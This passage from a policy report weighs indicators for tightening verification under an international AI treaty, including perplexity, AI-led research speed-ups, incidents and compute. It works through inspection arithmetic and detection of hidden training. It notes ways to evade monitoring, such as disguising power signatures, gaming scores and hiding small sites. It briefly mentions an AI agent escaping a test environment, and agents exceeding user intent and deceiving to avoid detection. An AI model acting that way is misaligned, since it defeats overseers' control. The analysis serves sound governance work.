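| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, creates most of the model's abilities, and that later techniques mainly bring them out. Tests go out of date as models improve, but prediction error stays informative. He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which ability would appear at which score. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before one of them, with a score of about 0.76, began solving them in quick succession.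 He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that safety work would probably not keep up.

He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and could then go on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026, citing Reuters). It is a proposal for companies, and crossing a limit would break a commitment rather than bring in inspectors, but a treaty could use the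 same measurements.

A trigger based on a model's prediction error would give good warning. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error on the company's own code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can therefore estimate, before a large run begins, whether the model's error will cross a threshold such as 0.70, but not what the model will be able to do at that point.

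#### What the measure leaves out

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not capture progress outside pretraining, above all the large gains from letting a model reason at length. And nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable.

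Log-perplexity's most damaging flaw as a trigger is that it does not capture the effects of later training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a clause based on log-perplexity alone would not have been triggered. Mowshowitz also doubts that the fall to 0.76 caused the leap in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too. He still thinks companies should publish the figures.

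Trigger levels are hard to choose because the lowest possible score is unknown. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the error that could still be removed. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes about a sixth. Drafters who spaced their levels evenly might find that most of the danger fell within the last few.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that per-token scores favour some developers. Anthropic's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models would look much closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Manheim answered that other companies should not have to argue for a correction to make the rule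 fair.

The adjustment is indeed easy. Suppose two developers test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text, a byte being a fixed unit of computer storage. Developer A's tokeniser cuts the text into 250 tokens and its model averages an error of 0.80, for a total of 200. Developer B's cuts it into 320 tokens and its model averages 0.65, for a total of 208. Judged per token, B is already past Pachocki's window and A is far from it, yet A's model predicted the text better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes, which is the same for both, removes the distortion:

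bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A scores about 0.289 and B about 0.300. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this unit when he published a score for the company's MAI-2 Base, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had run it on OpenAI's test text, where it scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so they could compare the figures directly.

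Even when counting by bytes, inspectors must still choose which text to use. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that Pachocki's numbers come from a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to get the same access. A shared public text would solve the access problem, but developers could train on it. Inspectors might instead use text written after training ended. They would then need to run an old reference model on every new text to tell whether a better score came from a better model or an easier text.

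A developer that knew the text in advance could still manipulate the result. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company could surely raise its model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Manheim conceded that a company could do this deliberately on a known text, but he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

Stein-Perlman's other objections apply more strongly to a cap than to a trigger for inspection. He would rather cap computing power, because a limit on pretraining still lets developers improve their models by other means and accumulate better algorithms. Missing some progress does less harm when log-perplexity is used as a trigger, provided that inspectors also monitor something else.

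### AI research done by AI

Many people in the field worry most that AI will speed up its own development until nobody can follow it. A measure of how much research AI already does would address that worry directly and might give warning before the resulting models exist.

A company can report the share of its research work that AI does or the speed at which the research produces results. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rival government could not repeat the measurement without reading the company's research records, and a slightly different definition of leading a project could change the figure substantially. Once the share reaches 100%, it also cannot reflect any further increase in the pace of research.

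METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence on how fast AI capability is growing. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test results, compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure, an index combining many test scores, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

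Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR's own judgement was that the pace was about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The second caveat is awkward for a treaty because any indicator that compares today's pace with the past depends on which past period the drafters choose.

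Staff impressions would be an even worse trigger. In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company.

The case also shows how much can depend on a small difference near a trigger level. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, it said a factor above 2 was plausible. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor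 of 1.97. If a treaty had set its trigger at 2, inspectors and the company would have been left arguing over a difference of 0.03, although the estimate's uncertainty is many times larger.

Measurements based on released models lag behind the capabilities developers have internally. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists three estimates published within about six weeks: at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's review took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models in roughly that time. A treaty that used this indicator would need evaluators on site all year.

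The hardest part is checking the measurement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR had agreed beforehand that it could. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quoted him as saying that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". His reason is fair, and it would be stronger between the United States and China. Inspectors trusted by both sides could see the evidence and report only the result, but each government would then have to believe a number about its rival that it could not examine.

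### Serious incidents

The parties could also tighten verification after an incident, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment and attacking another company's computers. An incident proves that a model could do harm in practice, which no test score does, and a serious one would make stricter inspection easier to defend at home.

The parties would need a scale for rating how serious an incident is. In a June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). A treaty might count an incident only if it scored high on both. But graders would have to judge what the agent knew, and two governments might well interpret the same log differently.

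Incidents make a poor main trigger because they give no warning of the first disaster. They also depend on both a developer's precautions and its model's ability, so a careful company with a very capable model might have none. Worse, a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so a trigger based on the number of reports would penalize close monitoring. Requiring disclosure would help somewhat. Lifland supports a requirement in Amodei's proposed legislation that companies publicly disclose serious incidents they attribute to a new model.

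### Combining the indicators

The table rates the six candidates on the five questions. The ratings are judgements, and better tools could change several of them.

| Indicator | Tracks danger? | Early warning? | Can a rival check it? | Hard to manipulate? | Works at high levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, before training | Yes, by tracking chips | Fairly | Yes, if the level is revised |
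| Dangerous-ability tests | Closely, for the ability tested | Only once a model exists | With access to the model | No | No |
| Time horizon | For software and research work | Only once a model exists | With access and agreed scoring | No | Not above 16 hours at present |
| Log-perplexity | For pretraining only | Yes, by prediction | With access and a shared text | Not on a known text | Until it nears the minimum |
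| AI-led research | Closely, for runaway progress | Yes | Hardly | No | Speed does, share does not |
| Serious incidents | Partly | No | Only if they leave traces outside | No | Yes |

Since each indicator fails in some cases, a treaty would probably use several and need a rule for when they disagree. Verification could tighten when any one indicator crosses its threshold, when a majority do, or only when all do.

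Suppose a treaty uses three indicators. Each has a 20% chance of missing a real crossing of the capability level that worries the parties, and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm when capability hasn't crossed that level. If their errors are independent, the "any one" rule misses a real crossing only when all three indicators miss it, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The rule triggers falsely when at least one indicator gives a false alarm, which has probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

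| Rule | Misses a real crossing | Triggers falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three looks like a poor rule for verification. It misses almost half of all real crossings, and a developer that wants to avoid inspection has to suppress only one reading. The developer would have to suppress two readings under the majority rule and all three under the "any one" rule.

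The choice between the "any one" rule and the majority rule depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose there is a one in five chance that capability has crossed the level. Moving from the majority rule to "any one" prevents a missed crossing with probability 0.2 × (0.104 − 0.008), or about 1.9%. It adds a false trigger with probability 0.8 × (0.271 − 0.028), or about 19.4%. The "any one" rule is therefore better if a missed crossing is more than about ten times as harmful as a false trigger.

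For a mild step, such as more frequent compute reports, that seems likely, because a false trigger would add little more than paperwork. It is less clear for a step that opens sensitive sites to a rival, where a majority rule would probably be easier to accept. The chance of a false trigger also grows with repeated readings. If the parties took independent readings once a year and capability stayed below the level, the probability of at least one false trigger within five years would be about 79% under the "any one" rule and about 13% under the majority rule.

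All of these figures rest on the assumption that the indicators fail independently, which is optimistic. If a developer hides a model altogether, inspectors can't test it, measure its log-perplexity or time its work. If that happens in one case out of ten and the earlier error rates hold for the rest, the "any one" rule misses about 10.7% of real crossings instead of 0.8%. A fourth test of declared models would hardly help, but an estimate of compute from chip counts and electricity use might, because inspectors can make one without knowing that the model exists.

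## How much should verification tighten at each level?

Each step should raise the detection probability to whatever deters cheating at that level of capability. With the invented payoffs from the deterrence example, the required probability was 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.9. The schedule below converts those probabilities into numbers of inspections. Its numbers are also invented, but the arithmetic shows where sending more inspectors is no longer enough.

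### Counting visits

Suppose governments have declared 100 data centres, and one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. In each round, inspectors pick sites at random and arrive without warning. A visit to the violating site finds the violation with probability 0.8, because the operator may have hidden the evidence or the inspectors may overlook it. If they visit n sites once each, the detection probability is:

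p = (n / 100) × 0.8

A requirement of 0.2 takes 25 visits, and a requirement of 0.5 takes 63 (62.5 rounded up). For 0.9, the formula gives 112.5 sites, but there are only 100, and visiting each of them once achieves at most 0.8.

Inspectors could go twice. If the two visits are independent, both miss the violation with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so a pair of visits finds it with probability 0.96. Inspectors then have to cover 94 sites, which takes 188 visits. (Nuclear inspectors plan their samples with more elaborate formulas of this kind.)

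| Step | Required detection probability | Sites visited | Visits to each | Visits per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Two | 0.5 | 63 | 1 | 63 |
| Three | 0.9 | 94 | 2 | 188 |

Between steps two and three, the required probability less than doubles, while the number of visits triples. Even triple the visits is an optimistic estimate, because the visits probably aren't independent. An operator who fooled one team may well fool the next in the same way. If one violation in ten leaves no evidence that a visit could find, and a single visit still catches 80% of all violations, then two visits to every site give a detection probability of about 0.89, and no number of further visits can raise it to 0.9.

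Improving the inspection method helps more than adding visits. If a single visit found 95% of violations, 95 visits would be enough for step three. The upper steps therefore need better methods as well as more visits.

### Sites that nobody declared

The calculation covers only declared sites, but a government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose a search for secret sites would find one with probability 0.3. Once inspections of declared sites have a better chance than that of catching a violation, the government will cheat at a secret site instead. The inspectors' chance of catching it then stays at 0.3, however many declared sites they visit.

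In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and asked which would fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation fell. They expect that inspectors could keep control of known chips and track new ones from the few factories that make them, but that efforts to find chips already hidden would break down.

Smaller data centres are harder to detect. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that.

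Ownership records help, but they leave many chips untraced. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

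If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement begins. Chips that disappear before tracking starts may stay hidden through every later step. The search for undeclared sites therefore belongs in step one, even though it sounds like a measure for a stricter stage.

### Matching methods to steps

Many of the methods aren't ready, so the order in which they become available limits what each step can require. The table assigns the main methods to the illustrative steps and gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each would take to design and install.

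| Method | Begins at | Time to design and install |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Step one | Under 1 year |
| Chip counts at declared sites | Step one | Under 1 year |
| Satellite search for undeclared sites | Step one | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a site | Step two | Under 2 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Step two | 1–2 years |
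| Sensors for power use and network traffic | Step two | 1–3 years |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Step three | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring hardware beside each chip | Step three | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without it, everything would take longer.

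#### Step one

Step one can rely on what already exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, but how well they work is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

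*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) advises limiting inspections to the largest clusters of chips and designing them to protect trade secrets. That suits a mild first step but becomes riskier later, because a developer may be able to train one model across many small sites. A violator would do better to split the run among undeclared sites, since splitting it among declared ones helps inspectors. If five of the 100 sites were violating, the 25 visits of step one would find at least one of them about 68% of the time, assuming each is as easy to recognise as before.

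#### Step two

At step two, inspectors leave equipment at the site. Power meters look promising because nobody has to trust the operator's chips or read its code. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions doesn't produce this rhythm.

In April 2026, Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham reported rates from simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They adapted a sonar method that follows a signal as it drifts, and tested it on simulated power-meter readings. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a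 false-alarm rate of 1%.

They then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The only one that often worked was wildly varying how much work the chips did between exchanges. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a small training experiment, this disguise also nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

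Meters alone would therefore fall just short of the 0.9 that step three requires, and watching for longer would hardly help, because the method would never flag most of the runs it missed at first. But if meters at all 100 sites catch 87% of violations, and visits are independent of them, inspectors reach 0.9 with 29 visits a round instead of 188.

That figure comes from simulated data, and other software with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. The method also distinguishes training from answering users, so inspectors would learn little from it at a site that openly trains permitted models. If inspectors restarted the test every day at 100 sites, a rate of 0.1% would produce about three false alarms a month, and each would need an explanation or a visit.

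#### Step three

At step three, inspectors have to check what the chips are calculating. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The operator keeps a full record of every training run. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the declared runs to check that they lead to those snapshots. A snapshot that fits no declared run would expose a hidden run. The design needs secure chips and a place where both sides trust the equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a place is one to six years away.

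Scher and Thiergart also describe a less intrusive arrangement. Inspectors get temporary access to the code while the chips do an approved task. They record the site's power use and network traffic during the task, then monitor only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take under two years. Its weakness is that inspectors must look at the code again for every new kind of work.

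Another option is to record everything that passes through the link between a data centre and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. The record would provide evidence of what a declared site was doing. The proposal explicitly excludes finding undeclared chips, so finding secret sites would require other methods.

Counters built into chips are the furthest from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. He finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least mature.

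An agreement also has to say what happens if a step begins before its verification methods are ready. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Switching off chips is technically simple but very expensive for the operator, who would have a strong reason to help develop better verification methods. Scher and colleagues compare their permanent inspections to those in American slaughterhouses, which may not operate without a government inspector on site. But a slaughterhouse answers to its own government, while a state that has to switch off its best data centres because a rival's inspectors are unsure might leave the agreement.

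### What inspectors must find, and how soon

A detection probability means little until the agreement defines the violation, so the detection goal also needs a time limit and a size limit.

The time limit must be shorter than the violating training run, because once the run ends its owner can copy and hide the model. At half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days, so a run of that size could fit between two monthly visits. If other governments need a week to respond, inspectors have 16 days to find the violation, and they would have to make step three's 188 visits every 16 days, or about 12 a day. That pace would be hard to sustain, which is another reason to use continuous monitoring. Shavit's snapshots could reveal a run from the past few months. This evidence would help governments justify a penalty, but it would come too late to stop the model.

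The size limit is the smallest training run that inspectors must be able to find. Like a trigger based on compute, it has to fall as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP should drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. At twofold gains, the limit should fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after two years. At sixfold gains, it should fall to about 2.8 × 10²³, nine times lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects similarly uncertain estimates. One, based on 231 language models, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. Another, based on the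 falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them, is 3.22 times a year, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75.

Other methods don't narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of compute and found yearly improvements of 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the rate of progress depends on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, but the paper finds perhaps only a 20-fold gain for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Treaty drafters should therefore use estimates from large models, since small experiments could lead them to lower the limit far too slowly.

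Whoever sets the compute limit will probably lower it too quickly or too slowly. If the limit falls sixfold each year while training efficiency triples, after two years inspectors will be examining runs four times smaller than necessary. If the limit falls threefold each year while efficiency grows sixfold, after two years a violator can use four times as much compute as the forbidden capability needs without crossing the limit. Lowering it too slowly is worse for deterrence, so it makes sense to lower the limit quickly and raise it again if the evidence allows.

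A lower limit means more work even at sites inspectors already know about. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and a forbidden run uses 1,000 of them. Under a plan like Shavit's, inspectors need to examine about 230 randomly chosen chips to have a 90% chance of including at least one from the run. If the same run needs only 111 chips two years later, they have to examine about 2,050. MIRI's *Summary* of its report on verification adds that governments will eventually have to widen the definition of AI chips, although most ordinary processors are currently too weak to matter.

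Lower chip requirements weaken the search for secret sites more. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in one year and only about 1,000 two years later. Satellites can usually recognise a site of the first size, but one of the second size looks like a supermarket from above. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 26 days. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, so the layers would not cover a run like this.

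Inspectors also cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features his plan requires and some in places that governments may not be able to find. Inspectors can reliably detect only runs too large for those chips. If a smaller run can produce a dangerous capability, no step in the schedule will meet its detection goal, and the parties will have to rely on heavier penalties or on limiting the research that makes training cheaper.

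### Starting early enough

A new step doesn't work from the day of the determination. Governments have to hire and train inspectors, install equipment and settle the terms of access to each site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had no model agreement on inspections until thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The trigger level therefore has to be lower than the level at which the step must operate:

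trigger level = operating level / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose step three must operate by the time AI models reach a time horizon of 16 hours. Inspectors need 12 months to prepare, and time horizons double every 4 months. The time horizon will double three times while inspectors prepare, so the trigger has to be 16 / 8, or 2 hours.

Measuring also takes time. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a determination came that long after a model crossed the level, the trigger would have to drop to about 1 hour 17 minutes.

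The formula assumes that the parties know the doubling time. If progress slows to one doubling every 7 months, the time horizon takes 21 months to grow from 2 hours to 16, and the inspectors are ready nine months early. If it doubles every 2 months instead, it reaches 16 hours after six months and 128 hours by the time the inspectors are ready. Having inspectors ready too early wastes some money, but having them ready too late leaves six months of weak deterrence at the stage that worried the parties, so the parties should plan for faster progress than they expect.

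Whether models have passed a 2-hour trigger also depends on the success rate used. At METR's 50% success rate, the best public models were already far past 2 hours in early 2026, so an agreement signed today using that rate could not have step three ready in time. At the 80% rate, they had not yet reached 2 hours, though newer models probably have.

A trigger based on training compute needs a similar margin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold each year. A step that takes a year to prepare and must operate at 10²⁷ FLOP therefore needs a trigger of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

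No capability trigger can give enough warning for hardware such as counters built into chips. Even the shortest time Ansari cites is five and a half years, including the rollout. With time horizons doubling every 4 months, the formula would set the trigger at a task that takes a person less than a second. The parties would have to start paying for the counters when they signed, and the clause could only determine when to switch them on.

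The parties could use two levels so that an early trigger doesn't look like an excuse for strict inspections long before anyone needs them. At 2 hours, governments would begin hiring inspectors and installing equipment. Stricter visits would start at 16 hours, or when the inspectors were ready if that came later. If progress stopped at 10 hours, the parties would have paid for unneeded preparations, but nobody would have opened a sensitive site to a rival.

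### Relaxing a step

Governments will probably accept a strict step more easily if they know how it can end. There seems to be no published proposal for this, so the rules and numbers below are only suggestions.

A time horizon based on the best model yet built will rarely fall, because companies keep the knowledge needed to build it, but it can fall if evaluators correct a mistake. Some other indicators, such as the number of serious incidents, can go down as well as up. Separately, better methods can reduce the number of visits needed to meet the same standard. If new meters let inspectors reach 0.9 with 29 visits instead of 188, the parties can drop the other 159.

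If a step began and ended at the same level, small measurement errors could switch it on and off. Suppose the true value sits exactly at the trigger level, and each quarterly reading is equally likely to fall above or below it. Over three years of readings, the step would start or stop five or six times on average, so inspectors would often have to leave soon after they arrived.

Setting the exit level below the entry level prevents most of this. A step that starts at 16 hours might end only after four quarterly readings in a row fall below 8. If a reading falls below the exit level by chance one time in ten, four independent readings all do so one time in 10,000. If capability really has fallen, and each reading has a 95% chance of showing it, the step has about an 81% chance of ending within the year. The waiting period also makes it harder for a developer to end inspections by hiding its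 results for a few months.

But these rules can make a false trigger last much longer. Suppose METR's mistaken reading of 14.5 hours had set off a step with a 13-hour trigger and an 8-hour exit level. The corrected reading of 12 hours would not have ended the step, although no model had crossed the trigger. The agreement therefore needs a separate rule that ends the step at once if the evaluators withdraw the reading that led to the determination. Only the evaluators should be able to withdraw a reading, because a government that could declare an error would have a veto.

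The harm from a false trigger also depends on the step. With monthly rounds, a false trigger that lasts a year adds 456 visits if it moves inspections from step one to step two, and 1,500 if it moves them from step two to step three. The expense may matter less than the exposure of code, because inspectors will still remember what they read after they remove their meters and stop visiting.

The parties could therefore begin extra visits and metering after one reading above the trigger, and require a second reading before inspectors see any code. Waiting for the second reading adds another delay, so the trigger for access to code has to be lower. If the second reading comes three months later and time horizons double every 4 months, that trigger has to be about 1 hour 11 minutes instead of 2 hours.

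## How do AI developers' if-then commitments compare, and did they hold?

No government has tried tightening verification requirements automatically as evidence of AI capability accumulates, but AI companies have applied something similar to themselves since 2023. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards, or to stop, if its model reaches a certain capability. Companies have mostly kept the promises that demanded little of them, but Anthropic withdrew its most demanding one before the company had to act on it.

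### The framework of 2024

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer names a *tripwire*, a capability that would make a model dangerous without new precautions. His example is a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer then tests for that capability. If a model has it, the developer must ensure that users can't coax the advice out of the model and that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions must not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

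Karnofsky thought that people who disagreed about the pace of AI could accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expected the triggering capability soon would expect safeguards soon, while those who thought it would never arrive would be agreeing to little more than tests. The case for a tightening clause applies the same argument to governments.

Testing is the difficult part, because nobody can run a trial in which amateurs try to make a real weapon with a model's help. A trial with a harmless pathogen is possible but slow and expensive, so developers mostly asked their models questions about biology and chemistry. Righetti also noted that such questions can show that a model is probably safe but not that it is dangerous.

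In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could still rule out the danger, and the developer should act as though the model had the capability.

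He suggested six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyber operations, and one each for persuasion and automated AI research. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He left out risks that quick, cheap safeguards could remove, because developers can adopt those safeguards as soon as a risk looks plausible. Treaty drafters could likewise require cheap checks from the first day and use triggers only for expensive ones.

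### Company policies beside a tightening clause

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve provided for changes to the policy itself.

The thresholds vary in precision. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions because it wants flexibility while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A treaty could copy that rule, because a schedule cannot tighten further once its last step has begun.

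The table compares the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI with a tightening clause.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Tightening clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | Anthropic | OpenAI | The parties jointly |
| Who measures | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | OpenAI | Evaluators the parties accept |
| What crossing it triggers | Mostly safeguards | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development | Closer inspection |
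| Who can rewrite the rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | The parties jointly |
| What a breach costs | Reputation, possibly legal penalties | Reputation, possibly legal penalties | Whatever the other parties impose |

Most company thresholds trigger better protection of the model rather than closer scrutiny of the company. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for AI that automates AI research, triggers both. Anthropic would cross it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase. In the policy's example of doubling, a developer that normally increases its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) ninefold each year would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

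At that threshold, Anthropic plans, among other things, to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work. It would also publish reports on its safeguards and submit them to at least one disinterested outside expert. This resembles a small tightening clause, with an indicator, a trigger level and a step that brings in outsiders. But Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been reached, chooses the reviewer and can change the threshold.

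METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is very close to the policy's threshold. That estimate alone wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it, because the policy also compares the current pace with the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models. Anthropic gave METR's staff access without waiting to cross the threshold.

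California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that breaks its own policy may face a legal penalty. However, each developer writes its own framework, and Anthropic meets such legal requirements with a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy would not necessarily break the law.

The damage to a company's reputation from changing a commitment depends on how many people believed it. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in a post quoted in a LessWrong discussion that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. The change also brought no obvious commercial penalty. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that nine months later, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering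 on record, raising $81 billion.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

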